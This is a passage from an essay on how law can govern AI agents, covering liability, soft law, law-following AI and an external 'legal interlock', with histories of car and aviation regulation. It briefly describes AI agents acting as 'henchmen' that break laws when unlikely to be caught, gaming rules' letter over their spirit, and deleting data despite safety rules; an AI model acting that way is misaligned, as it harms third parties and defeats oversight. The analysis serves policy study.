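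The bakery could seek compensation from the agent's developer, but their contract may well limit what the developer owes. Easterbrook would enforce that limit because he sees terms as part of a product, like the size of a computer's disk, and better terms cost more. The *economic loss rule* often bars negligence claims when the loss is purely financial. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, found that American courts never settled on a stable version of this rule in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005.

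The position changes if the bakery uses the flour and a customer with a soya allergy falls ill. The bakery should have read the label and can be held liable under ordinary negligence law. The developer's liability depends on *foreseeability*, meaning whether a careful company would have expected this kind of harm. Any developer can foresee that a purchasing agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing, but whether it should foresee a sick customer depends on how broadly a judge describes the harm. *Res ipsa loquitur* may not help the customer prove that the developer was negligent, because even a carefully built agent makes mistakes.

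Diamantis's standard would give a clearer answer, if someone had the figures. Say people place a quarter of such orders and make 4 harmful mistakes per 10,000, while AI agents place the rest and make 1 per 10,000. Weighted by orders, the average is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75. An agent that makes 2 per 10,000 fails the standard, even though it makes half as many harmful mistakes as a person. The threshold tightens automatically as agents improve and take over more orders, unlike a number fixed in a statute.

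None of these doctrines helps if nobody can find the agent's operator. Suppose someone using a false name runs an agent on a rented server, has it order the flour, and collects the sacks before the payment fails. That person has broken a contract and probably committed fraud, but the wholesaler doesn't know whom to sue. Strict liability and *res ipsa loquitur* make it easier to win against a defendant, but they don't help identify one. Whether people can be identified online depends on how systems are designed. Lessig considered digital certificates that would prove a user's age, and warned that certificates proving more would enable much wider control. Wholesalers could refuse any agent that carried no proof of who is responsible for it, without waiting for a statute, but only if agents had a common way to carry that proof.

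## The view that standards and built-in rules can fill the gap

A standards body could give agents a common way to prove who is responsible for them. Banks have a strong reason to want such a standard. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that some banks now block outside agents from customer accounts. It quotes a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who attributes this to the lack of agreed standards for verifying an agent, establishing what its customer authorised and determining who is liable.

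Supporters of this view propose that voluntary codes and standards should come first, with statutes following. They also propose building rules into agents, or into the systems they act through, so that an action takes effect only if it complies with the rules.

### Soft law first, statutes later

In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), the policy analysts Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer argued that US agencies already governed many new technologies through guidance, workshops and statements of best practice. This soft law is quick because nobody has to win a vote, complete a rulemaking or defend the result in court. The US Department of Transportation issued guidance on automated vehicles in September 2016 and replaced it a year later. A bill on the same subject passed the House in 2017 but stalled in the Senate.

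Codes and standards can be written quickly, but several groups may write overlapping ones while nobody covers an obvious danger. In 2015 Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a *governance coordinating committee* for each emerging technology. The committee would track the codes, standards and statutes that others were writing, point out gaps and conflicts, and bring the parties together, but it would not write the rules itself. A committee for AI agents might have noticed the gap in Railway's delay on deletions.

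Companies also need a reason to follow codes. Governments and large companies can make compliance a condition of their purchasing contracts, which binds suppliers as soon as they sign. A legislature could reduce liability for companies that follow a recognised code, for example by capping damages, but that would require a statute.

Insurers can act sooner, by offering discounts to companies that adopt safeguards. Suppose a hosting company has a 2% chance each year of a $1 million claim over data that agents have deleted, an expected cost of $20,000 a year. If a mandatory delay on deletions lowers the chance to 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $5,000, and the insurer can take up to $15,000 off the premium without losing money. The company will probably add the delay if it costs less than the discount. But if the company's contracts let it avoid paying for lost data, it has no claims to insure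 and no discount to earn, although its customers lose just as much. Insurance therefore encourages safeguards only where companies are liable for the harm. The incentives also fail if companies sign a code and then ignore it, which only data on compliance can reveal.

### Agents that follow the law

Older plans for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each legal rule into code. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can read statutes and cases as written and look up changes to them. They want agents that serve their users but refuse to break important laws for them.

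They contrast such an agent with an *AI henchman*, which obeys the law only when doing so suits its user. A henchman would avoid a fraud the police were likely to discover but might commit one they were likely to miss. Making users liable for their agents therefore mainly deters wrongs that someone can detect and prove.

O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on agents without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical assessment of the proposal, points to a precedent in Spain. People would still have to enforce the duties. A developer might owe damages for releasing a henchman, or a court might cancel a contract that a henchman had tricked someone into signing. For government work, O'Keefe and colleagues would also require each agent to pass a test before deployment, since legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits.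 They are unsure what to require of private companies before deployment.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes other approaches besides having agents obey legal rules. An agent could use lawyers' methods of interpretation. If its instructions say "respect privacy" and a user asks it to unmask an anonymous account, it could consider similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction. Designers could also model agents on legal relationships. Agency law sometimes requires a human agent to ask for clarification, and an AI agent designed the same way might have asked the bakery about the soya. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound for safe conduct and say it does not replace the liability of the people behind an agent.

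The main technical weakness is reliability. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods do not strongly guarantee that an advanced agent will do as its designers intend. An instruction to obey the law could fail as PocketOS's safety rules did.

### A flour order with the rules built in

Blycha and colleagues put the rules outside the agent. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture would check each significant action with software that the agent cannot reach. Their example is a payment between a bank's agent and a customer's agent, but the bakery's flour order would go through the same stages:

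1. **Identity.** The bakery enters its agent in an independent registry, which names the bakery's legal record as the one that answers for it. Before each check, software confirms that the running system is still the one the bakery registered.
2. **Authority.** The bakery signs a mandate that sets out, in ordinary language and in code, what the agent may do. The agent carries a signed credential based on the mandate. The wholesaler's system can verify the credential without seeing the bakery's internal documents. If the agent delegates part of the job to another agent, it can pass on only authority that it already has.
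3. **Check.** Before the order leaves, a component called the *legal interlock* compares it with the mandate and with any contract between the companies. The interlock can allow the order, deny it, escalate it to a person, or forward it to the system that holds the agent's current legal status.
4. **Record.** The interlock records which agent acted, which version of which clause applied, the verdict, the time and a digital fingerprint of the message. The message itself normally stays with the two companies, and the fingerprint shows whether a copy produced later is genuine.
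5. **Redress.** The contract can settle in advance who bears a loss and how much they pay. If the companies still disagree, a court can use the records. The bakery can also revoke the agent's authority, and the wholesaler's system then rejects its orders.

This check might not have stopped the order for 200 sacks, because the bakery had capped the price but not the quantity. A limit of 30 sacks in the mandate would have blocked it, but someone would have had to think of setting one. The contract also would not help a customer with a soya allergy, who never signed it and would still depend on negligence law.

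The scheme does more about the buyer with a false name, because the wholesaler could turn away any unregistered agent. A wholesaler that did so before registration was common would also lose honest customers. Blycha and colleagues accept that the benefits grow with the share of agents registered. They suggest that governments create registries by extending digital identity legislation, so part of the plan would depend on legislatures, even though it is meant to make up for their slowness. Two companies that trade regularly could adopt shared contract terms sooner.

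Tests of the full architecture are still under way. The best evidence for it comes from a simpler system, a layer of fixed rules between users and AI models that advise on public services. Blycha and colleagues describe an evaluation by Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino of about 12,600 responses from four leading models, in which the layer improved every model. In an earlier study of ten models, a thinner version narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9. These results show that outside rules can make different models behave more alike, but because the systems only gave advice, they do not show that an interlock would judge a purchase correctly.

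### Vague rules and rules that people rightly break

A numerical limit, such as 30 sacks, is easy to turn into code, but a duty to act reasonably is not. In 1986 the computer scientists Marek Sergot and Robert Kowalski and their colleagues expressed the British Nationality Act as a logic program. Yet most official work on coding law is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on areas such as tax and benefit eligibility.

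Blycha and colleagues therefore leave the vague standard in ordinary language and attach a precise rule that need not mean the same thing. For instance, a contract might require an agent to act "as a good agent" and also to call home five times a day for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy. The interlock enforces the calls. A person or a designated AI model can judge compliance with the broader standard at the time, or a court can do so later. This makes part of the duty enforceable at once, but someone must still make the hardest judgment, which is whether the agent acted as a good agent.

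An agent that interprets the law for itself has to judge whether an action is legal before taking it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it rely on its own legal reasoning, but worry that it might act on eccentric conclusions. Alternatively, it could predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to exclude cases won by improper means, such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence. Prediction also helps little with rules that bind governments but rarely come before a court.

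Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, doubt that plain text can reliably convey values. They warn that vague written principles fail in new situations and need constant patching, and that a trading program might follow the letter of financial regulations while violating their spirit. Law has an advantage over a company's written principles because courts can patch it, but they do so slowly.

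Even a clear rule can be wrong to follow. Kolt and colleagues describe an autonomous car that obeys every traffic law and so disrupts practices that the public and lawmakers quietly accept, such as speeding in a medical emergency. A 10-kilometre drive to hospital takes 12 minutes at 50 km/h and seven and a half at 80. A human driver can speed and explain why afterwards to a police officer or a judge, who may excuse it, but a car that cannot exceed the limit rules this out. Lawmakers write many rules expecting that people will occasionally break them and that officials will overlook some of the breaches.

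Designers could let the car speed in emergencies, but then they would have to decide what counts as an emergency and how fast is too fast. If one manufacturer sold half the cars on the road, its answer would in practice set the speed limit for half the traffic. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that law-following agents should sometimes take actions that may be illegal under at least some laws, but they leave open when. Their proposal is much easier to apply to murder or fraud than to traffic, because hardly anyone wants exceptions to the laws against those crimes.

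### Who writes the rules

Companies usually have to follow the voluntary codes they write, which gives them both useful knowledge and a reason to make the codes lenient. AI companies also write the principles that govern their models, and O'Keefe and colleagues think law is a more legitimate source for those principles. They cite Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced racially diverse pictures when asked for German soldiers of 1943 and drew accusations of political bias. They argue that in a republic, elected representatives make the law, courts settle disputes about it, and people who dislike it can try to change it.

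The argument is strongest against a company that imposes its own moral views, but it weakens when someone has to choose which laws an agent follows, because the company's preferences can influence that choice. An agent whose developer, servers and user are in three countries may face three sets of laws. Kolt and colleagues consider it unresolved which jurisdiction's laws should apply and who should decide. They would require companies to disclose such design decisions so that outsiders can challenge them.

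*Law-Following AI 1*, a post from the 2022 series in which O'Keefe first set out the idea, limits the proposal to a defined set of human rules. A reader objected that an AI system that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That objection holds only if the system follows everyone's preferences. An agent that follows one user's preferences might commit fraud for that user, harming the other people whom the law against fraud protects.

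Some laws are unjust. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system must not carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, and they suggest international human rights as a possible check on national law. They admit that the answer is less clear for a law such as a tax that falls unfairly on a minority with little political power. Letting agents choose which laws to obey could undermine the rule of law, but having them obey every law could help a government oppress people. Kolt and colleagues also warn that AI systems may help draft the laws that govern them, and suggest that humans make consequential legal decisions.

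Blycha and colleagues also ask who should run the system that holds an agent's legal status. They oppose letting companies that build agents own or operate it, since nobody should judge their own case. But any operator can affect whether a business functions at all. They propose that operators owe a court or regulator duties that no contract can remove, and concede that nobody has yet settled how to regulate operators.

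Scholars are not close to agreeing on any of this. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars and is not intended as a consensus statement.

### Whether building in today's law freezes it

If programmers translated today's statutes into code, agents might keep enforcing rules that legislatures later repealed. All three proposals address this problem. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to consult the law as it stands when they act, and Kolt and colleagues note that what agents aim to follow then changes whenever legislators or judges change the law. In Blycha and colleagues' scheme, a contract can refer to a statute, and the interlock records which version it applied. Some governments already publish legislation in a form that software can query.

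These updates would not prevent a subtler kind of freezing. Law changes partly because people break rules, go to court and sometimes win. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. If obedient agents led to fewer court cases, bad rules would last longer under the mechanism that Rubin and Priest proposed.

Change could also come too abruptly. If every law-following agent adopted the latest ruling, one district judge could alter the conduct of millions of agents in a day, and a mistake would spread just as fast. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country, which would deliberately slow legal change.

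In addition, agents can follow only laws that already exist. Kolt and colleagues concede that the pacing problem will return when AI systems differ greatly from today's. An interlock that checked transfers one by one would allow every transfer in a bank run caused by agents, unless someone had already written a rule about total transfers.

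## Cars: how streets, licences and liability changed

People cite the car as evidence both that law adapts slowly and that society adapts quickly. In a 1913 editorial quoted by Shill (2021), the New York World complained that Americans put the car into reckless hands and "make no effective laws against its misuse". American cities switched from horses to motor vehicles in about ten years. Pearl (2020), in *Hands Off the Wheel*, argues that law had little to do with this change, and that cost, convenience and fashion drove most of it, with law following as a "clean-up crew".

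Rules and ideas about cars changed at different speeds. The first state statute came six years after the car arrived in the United States in 1895. Measured from that same year, ideas about who belonged in the street took about 35 years to change, driving tests took 64 years to reach every state, and Congress took 71 years to authorise national safety standards for new cars.

### How pedestrians lost the street

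In 1910 most people in American cities, including many motorists, thought the street was open to anyone who did not endanger or block others. People crossed where they liked, and children played in the roadway. A motorist who drove faster than a horse-drawn carriage and hurt someone was to blame. Norton (2007) points out in *Street Rivals* that people bought cars for their speed, so ordinary driving broke the norm.

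Judges mostly took the pedestrians' side. In 1913 one ruled that the streets of Chicago belonged "to the city, not to the automobilists". In 1921 another struck down a rule in Joliet, Illinois, that made pedestrians cross at right angles or on crosswalks. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes a New York judge who said in 1923 that nobody had an inherent right to drive.

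Cities had little success controlling pedestrians with rules alone. From 1915 they painted crosswalks, which most people ignored. When police in Kansas City tried to keep pedestrians out of the roadway, some women hit the officers with their parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement. Rules for drivers were no more effective. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour, which police could hardly enforce.

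Some people therefore wanted the car itself to enforce the limit. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring governors, devices that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car businesses ran an expensive campaign against the measure, and it lost by seven to one. Many signers must have stayed at home or changed their minds, because if they had all voted for it, a seven-to-one defeat would have taken 294,000 votes against, in a city of about 400,000 people including children.

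The Cincinnati vote frightened the car industry even though the industry won. Car dealers and motor clubs had usually supported city "safety weeks", but the parades and posters often showed cars as killers. Norton argues that the vote, more than anything else, convinced the industry that it had to change people's idea of what a street was for.

A "jay" was a country person who did not know how to behave in a city, and by 1909 Chicago drivers were complaining about "jay walking". Safety campaigners used the insult to embarrass pedestrians. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa Claus suit shouted it through a megaphone at careless pedestrians. In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled people into mock outdoor courts and lectured them in front of a crowd. In Grand Rapids in 1921, Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable in the days of horses but was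 now dangerous. In Detroit in 1925, 1,300 schoolchildren watched a jury of pupils convict a twelve-year-old of jaywalking and impose a week of washing blackboards.

The industry also influenced the newspapers. In 1924 its main trade association began giving reporters blank forms for recording accidents. It compiled the answers and sent the papers its own conclusions about who was at fault. George Graham, who ran the project, had decided before the first forms came back that pedestrians caused most accidents. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles using some form of "jaywalker" in all the years up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone.

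Pedestrians and their allies also tried ridicule, but they were less organised. "Jay driver" appeared in newspapers and on the Chicago stage but didn't catch on. In 1922 the American Automobile Association (AAA) paid $25 for the word "flivverboob", meaning an inconsiderate driver, but did little to promote it.

Los Angeles used both publicity and law to change how pedestrians crossed the street. Earlier police rules had no apparent effect, and pedestrians ignored signs that the local automobile club paid for and put up. In 1924 a traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft an ordinance. It required downtown pedestrians to cross at crosswalks and obey signals. Where there was no signal, they could stop cars by raising a hand.

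The ordinance took effect in January 1925, but the automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcing it. In the week before enforcement began, every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks on the new rules. At first, police mostly blew whistles at offenders, who went back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. Relying on whistles also kept the rules away from judges who might have struck them down. Police stepped up enforcement after months of warnings, and by the following winter a visiting reporter found that pedestrians obeyed the signals. Other cities copied the ordinance.

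In Norton's account, police could enforce the rule only after an organised interest group had changed the norm. Los Angeles is the best evidence for this, because similar rules had failed there a few years earlier. But it is a single city, and E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club described its people as already "motor-minded". The reports of success came from Lefferts and a journalist, not from counts of people crossing. Norton also accepts that the danger from cars drove people off the street. Few pedestrians trusted a raised hand to stop a car. People may therefore have got out of the way because of fear and come to see it as their duty because of the campaign.

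This matters for Pearl's argument that parents and children, who learned to look both ways, saved more young lives than regulation did. Organizations promoted those habits, and by the late 1920s the AAA was the leader in classroom safety lessons. *Americans Shouldn't Have to Drive, but the Law Insists on It* (Shill, 2019) argues that the law also did more than respond to the car's harms, because it helped the car displace its alternatives.

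### A British rule that came too early

Britain's first law covering cars was written for steam engines, before the country had any cars. In the 1860s steam engines weighing 12 to 14 tons used British roads, and one member of Parliament described machines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide. The Locomotive Act of 1865, now better known as the Red Flag Act, covered every road vehicle powered by steam or anything else except animals. It required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles per hour on open roads and two in towns.

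*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, describes how uncertain the legislators were. They argued over whether the flag-bearer should be 60 or 100 yards ahead, and whether that distance should be a minimum or a maximum. One member objected that slower engines would block traffic more.

The rules made some sense for a 14-ton engine, but by the 1890s they also applied to cars weighing about a ton, because the definition covered both. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons and let them travel at up to 14 miles per hour. This remedy was mostly a better definition, and a statute covering everything people call an AI agent could need the same repair.

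Critics usually say the Red Flag Act cost Britain its early lead in making cars. The article repeats this claim but says in a footnote that proving it is beyond its scope. Railway companies and operators of horse-drawn carriages had lobbied hard for the limits, so the act may be as much an example of protecting old industries as of legislating in haste. It also shows a flaw in measuring success by the time to the first rule. By that measure, Britain would rank as the fastest country, because the act came about 20 years before the first petrol cars.

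### Licences in 51 jurisdictions

American legislators rarely tried to keep cars off the roads, even though mobs in New York attacked cars at least 13 times in 1904. Pearl names only two notable places that banned them, the islands of Mount Desert in Maine and Nantucket in Massachusetts. Connecticut passed the first state motor vehicle law in 1901, when the country had 14,800 registered vehicles, according to the Federal Highway Administration series *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). Other states and towns soon wrote their own rules on licences, registration and traffic. By 1907 these differed so much that the AAA and the car industry were lobbying Congress for a federal law to override them, but licensing stayed with the states.

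A federal table, *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), gives dates for the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The median is the 26th of these 51 jurisdictions to act.

| Rule | First | Years after 1895 | Median jurisdiction | Last jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State motor vehicle law | 1901 | 6 | not in the table | not in the table |
| Driver's licence | 1903 | 8 | 1931, 28 years after the first | 1954, 51 years after the first |
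| Driving examination | 1908 | 13 | 1937, 29 years after the first | 1959, 51 years after the first |
| Compulsory insurance | 1927 | 32 | not in the table | New Hampshire still has no such law |
| Federal safety act for new cars | 1966 | 71 | national from the start | national from the start |

Early licences often required no examination. Massachusetts and Missouri both passed licence laws in 1903, but Missouri had no examination until 1952. Eleven jurisdictions introduced the licence and the examination in the same year. In the median jurisdiction the examination came five years after the licence, and in 19 jurisdictions it came at least ten years after. The dates of licence laws alone therefore overstate how quickly states began to check whether people could drive.

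These dates leave out partial rules, many of which covered paid drivers first. New York State licensed all drivers from 1924, but it had licensed chauffeurs since 1910, and New York City had licensed all drivers since 1917. The median also counts states rather than drivers. California, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania, all with large populations, had licence laws by 1924, although Illinois had none until 1939. *Hurst on Technology and the Law* (2022) quotes Willard Hurst, a historian of American law, on "the unplanned paths of the law's responses to the motor vehicle".

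Model statutes may have helped the slower states pass licence laws. In 1926 a national conference convened by the commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, produced the Uniform Vehicle Code, a set of model statutes that included one on licences. No state had to adopt the code, so it was soft law until a legislature passed it. Eighteen jurisdictions had passed a licence law in the previous 23 years, and another 28 did so in the next 13. The code spared legislators much of the drafting, but the number of cars was also growing, so the code cannot explain the whole increase.

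Rules for car makers took longest to arrive. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the federal government power to set binding safety standards for new cars, and the first general set applied to cars built from 1968. The standards gave car makers part of the duty of care that licences and speed limits had put on drivers, and they applied however carefully people drove.

In the 1970s, Americans experimented with air bags, new kinds of seat belt and ignition interlocks, according to a summary of an article by Jameson Wetmore (Legal History Blog, 2015). An interlock stopped the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Most 1974 models had one, and drivers disliked them so much that Congress barred regulators from requiring them that year. The Cincinnati governor had failed half a century earlier, apparently for a similar reason. People who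 tolerated a rule they could break did not want a machine that made them obey it. Designers of agents with built-in rules may meet the same resistance from customers, though probably less where the rule stops an agent rather than its user.

### Who paid for the harm

Negligence law covered cars from the start, as Dickinson's view of general law would predict. But the first lawsuits were mostly about horses that had bolted at the sight or sound of a car. Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the first cases about an invention may be quite unlike later ones, yet the rules judges make in the early cases can last surprisingly long.

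Early accident cases also tended to focus on the driver. In December 1900 Scientific American remarked that many accidents had happened because tyres came off the wheels that steered the car. But there was no agreed standard for a well-made car, and it was often impossible to tell a defect from a driver's mistake. It was easier to ask whether the driver had been speeding. Similarly, in the PocketOS case, Railway's Abdelwahab pointed to the narrower access tokens that the customer could have chosen.

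New York's highest court made it easier to sue manufacturers in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), but many injured people still had to recover their losses from another driver. Negligence law made careless drivers liable but didn't ensure that they could pay. Massachusetts addressed this with the first compulsory insurance law, which took effect in 1927, and most states later adopted requirements that vary widely. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog describes these laws as extending traditional legal principles to a new technology, but the extension required a statute, which came 32 years after the first cars. An AI agent has no money either, so the people it harms face a similar problem when the person or company behind it cannot pay.

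Compulsory insurance did not settle who should pay for crash injuries. Gifford (2018) argues in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* that changes in technology explain the most important changes in American tort law. Some states turned to no-fault insurance, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash. In other states, insurers settled claims so routinely that the results were similar. Massachusetts passed the first no-fault law in 1970, reopening the question of who should pay 75 years after the car arrived. The time to settle was therefore at least 75 years.

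*Engstrom on Cars and Torts* (Legal History Blog, 2018) summarises an article in which Nora Freeman Engstrom argues that some 3.5 million road deaths led to fundamental changes in the purposes and limits of American law. If she is right, American law dealt with the car partly by changing its general rules.

### Deaths per mile

Driving became far safer per mile. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1923, the first year for which it has a mileage estimate, and 1.38 in 2023, a fall of 93%. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, counts deaths more narrowly and put the 2023 rate at 1.26. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that the rate was 1.02 in the first half of 2026.

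The number of deaths has risen, though, because Americans drive much more. Norton estimates that well over 210,000 people died in traffic accidents in the 1920s, an average of more than 21,000 a year. The 2023 total was 40,901.

Very little of the fall in the rate can be credited to any one rule. The 1966 act is a good test, since it was national and applied to every new car. The rate that year was about 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles. The average yearly fall before and after the act was:

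- 1923 to 1966: 1 − (5.5 / 18.65)^(1/43) = 2.8% a year
- 1966 to 2023: 1 − (1.26 / 5.5)^(1/57) = 2.6% a year

The two periods look almost the same, and a reader could not identify the year of the act from these figures. The act may still have worked, because without it the rate might have stopped falling once the easy improvements were over. Safer cars also reached the road only as old ones wore out. To measure the effect, researchers would need a comparison, such as deaths in cars built just before and just after a standard took effect.

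The effect of licence laws is also hard to judge, because roads, cars and medical care were all changing by 1931, when the median jurisdiction passed its law. The road death rate can also rise without any obvious change in the rules. According to the National Safety Council, it rose by 15% between 2019 and 2023.

The shift in street norms must account for some of the early fall. In the 1920s about three out of four people killed in city traffic were pedestrians, so keeping people off the roadway would have saved lives even if drivers had been no more careful. It also meant that children could no longer play in the street, a loss that death rates don't measure.

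## Aviation: from unregulated flight to national and international rules

American aviation got national safety rules 23 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, while new cars had none until 71 years after the car reached the United States. Other questions about flying took much longer to settle, such as who owned the air above a farm and who paid when a plane fell on a house.

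| Year | Event | Years after 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Connecticut requires registered aircraft and licensed pilots | 8 |
| 1919 | Paris Convention: each country controls the air above its territory | 16 |
| 1926 | Air Commerce Act: the US government takes charge of air safety | 23 |
| 1944 | Chicago Convention: 52 countries sign the treaty that still governs international flight | 41 |
| 1946 | *United States v. Causby*: the Supreme Court rules on who owns the air | 43 |
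| 1958 | Federal Aviation Act: one independent US agency controls air traffic and safety | 55 |

The first aviation laws came in 1911, eight years after the Wrights' first flight and three years after they began flying in public. *Airborne Pioneers* (DeLuca) calls Connecticut's statute the world's first aviation law, though Britain's Parliament passed a short act on air navigation in the same month. One international rule is older than the aeroplane. *Who Owns the Sky?* (Huebert, 2010), a review of legal historian Stuart Banner's book of the same name, mentions treaties of 1899 and 1907 that banned dropping weapons from balloons. An American army lawyer remarked that nobody was doing this, and countries bombed one another in the First World War despite the treaties.

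State rules spread slowly. A national body that drafts model statutes approved a Uniform State Law for Aeronautics in the early 1920s, but by 1944 only 23 of the 48 states had enacted its airspace provisions, according to *Airspace Ownership Controversies in the United States* (Simoneau, 2023). Federal rules reached every state at once. The first were dated December 31, 1926, seven months after the Air Commerce Act, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. Only pilots and owners in interstate or foreign commerce needed licences, and they had until May 1927 to apply, but the traffic rules covered every aircraft. National rules came about 16 years after Connecticut's, whereas driver's licences took 28 years to reach the median jurisdiction.

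Aviation's safety rules took 55 years to settle, counting from 1903, if the 1958 act marks the end. In 1987, after 84 years, courts still disagreed about who should pay for damage on the ground. Aviation therefore settled its safety rules sooner than driving did, but not its liability rules.

Harm fell in the long run. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US airline had a major fatal crash. But 1947, two decades after the Air Commerce Act, had more aviation deaths than any year before it. Americans were flying about ten times as many passenger-miles as in 1938, so the total is a poor measure of the risk of each trip. Better engines and radar make it hard to credit the rules alone for the later improvement.

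### Who owned the air

Under an old common-law rule, landowners owned everything above their land, up to the sky. In 1902 Iowa's highest court applied the rule in holding that reaching an arm across a boundary was trespass, and in 1906 New York's held the same of a telephone company's overhead wire. Read literally, the rule made a pilot a trespasser over every property on the route.

Balloonists had flown since 1783, and landowners mostly did not mind. Banner apparently found nobody who had sued a balloonist merely for passing overhead. Neither side thought the balloonist was doing wrong, so social norms permitted flying over private land while it was still unlawful on paper.

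State legislators feared that permitting flight would mean taking landowners' property and having to pay for it. The uniform law avoided this problem by confirming that landowners owned the air but declaring that a public right of flight already existed, so the statute took nothing from them.

Banner uses *transaction costs*, the costs of finding the other party and making a deal, to explain why the law needed to change. Suppose a pilot's 200-mile route crosses 800 farms. If each owner would accept five cents, the permissions would cost $40, but if finding and writing to each owner cost a dollar, that would add $800. The flight would not happen, even though every owner would have agreed to it. An AI agent that visits thousands of websites would face a similar problem if it needed each owner's consent.

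The lawsuits that did come concerned low flights near airports, and courts disagreed about whether these were trespasses. In 1930 the highest court in Massachusetts held that flights below 500 feet were trespasses but refused to order the planes to stop because the landowners had not proved any damage. A federal court in Ohio also drew the line at 500 feet that year. In 1936 a federal appeals court in the West held that planes had not trespassed even though they often passed below 100 feet, because the landowners were not using that air. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

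Ten years later the court had another chance to rule, in a case brought by a chicken farmer. In 1942 military planes began using a small airfield near Greensboro, North Carolina. The approved landing path crossed Thomas Causby's farm 67 feet above the house. Frightened chickens flew into the walls, and about 150 died. The Causbys gave up the business and sued the government for taking their property without payment.

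In *United States v. Causby*, the U.S. Supreme Court said the old doctrine that land ownership extends upward without limit "has no place in the modern world", since Congress had made the air a public highway. But landowners still owned at least as much of the air as they could use in connection with the land. Flights low and frequent enough to interfere directly with that use took property, and the government had to pay for it. This was so even though its own aviation authority had approved the landing path, because Congress had opened only the air above the minimum safe altitude, which for airliners was 500 feet by day.

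The court declined to say exactly where a landowner's airspace ended. It also sent the case back because the lower court had awarded $2,000 without specifying how often, how low and for how long the government could fly over the farm.

Planes could fly for four decades before this question was answered because it affected only the low air near airports. Statutes and custom had already opened the rest. This history partly supports the view that general law is enough, since judges dropped an ancient rule that no longer made sense. But they relied on an act of Congress to do it, and acted only after someone's business had failed. In 1958 Congress extended public airspace to include the air needed for take-off and landing. Low-flying delivery drones have since revived the question of where a landowner's air ends, as Smithsonian magazine's *How Much of the Sky Overhead Do You Own?* explains.

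### Who paid for damage on the ground

The uniform law made the owner of an aircraft strictly liable for damage on the ground, while a pilot who was not the owner was liable only for negligence. *The Liability of an Aviator for Damage to Persons and Property* (Hearne, 1931) listed 15 states and territories with this rule. Arizona and Connecticut required proof of the pilot's negligence, several states had mixed rules, and others, including New York and Massachusetts, had no statute.

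Hearne thought strict liability was fair in some cases because a person on the ground never agreed to the risk and could not avoid it. England had imposed strict liability in 1920, and aviation there had made great strides. But the uniform law also made an owner pay if a thief crashed the plane or another pilot caused a collision. Hearne wanted judges to decide by cause instead. A careful pilot would pay after an engine failure or a hidden defect, but not after a collision that was someone else's fault. The choice of rule probably affected few cases. Investigators failed to find the cause of only about 8% of civil accidents in 1928, and in most of the rest, somebody appeared to have been careless.

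States later moved away from strict liability. Twenty-three had adopted the uniform law, according to *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company*, a 1987 decision by Washington State's highest court. The law's drafters considered it obsolete by 1943, and only six states still had the strict rule in 1987. In *Crosby*, Justice Callow and the majority chose negligence and overturned a judgment for landowners whose property a plane had damaged. Justice Brachtenbach dissented. A homeowner whose house was hit by a plane now had to prove that somebody was at fault, even though the same court had already held a restaurant strictly liable when a wine glass broke in a customer's hand.

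The most likely reason for the retreat from strict liability is that flying became ordinary. A 1938 legal description called it "ultra-hazardous" because nobody could fully control even a well-built plane. That argument weakened as planes improved, though a homeowner is no better able to investigate a crash now than in 1922. For AI agents, aviation is an example of how strict liability can serve as an early rule that legislatures relax once they understand the risk, although people who never chose the risk may then lose their protection.

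### How responsibility stayed with the pilot

Lawrence Sperry's autopilot first flew successfully in 1913. In 1947 a US military plane crossed the Atlantic under automatic control while most of the crew played cards or read. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, found that as machines did more of the flying, courts fitted autopilots into existing law, and responsibility stayed mainly with pilots and airlines rather than shifting to the makers.

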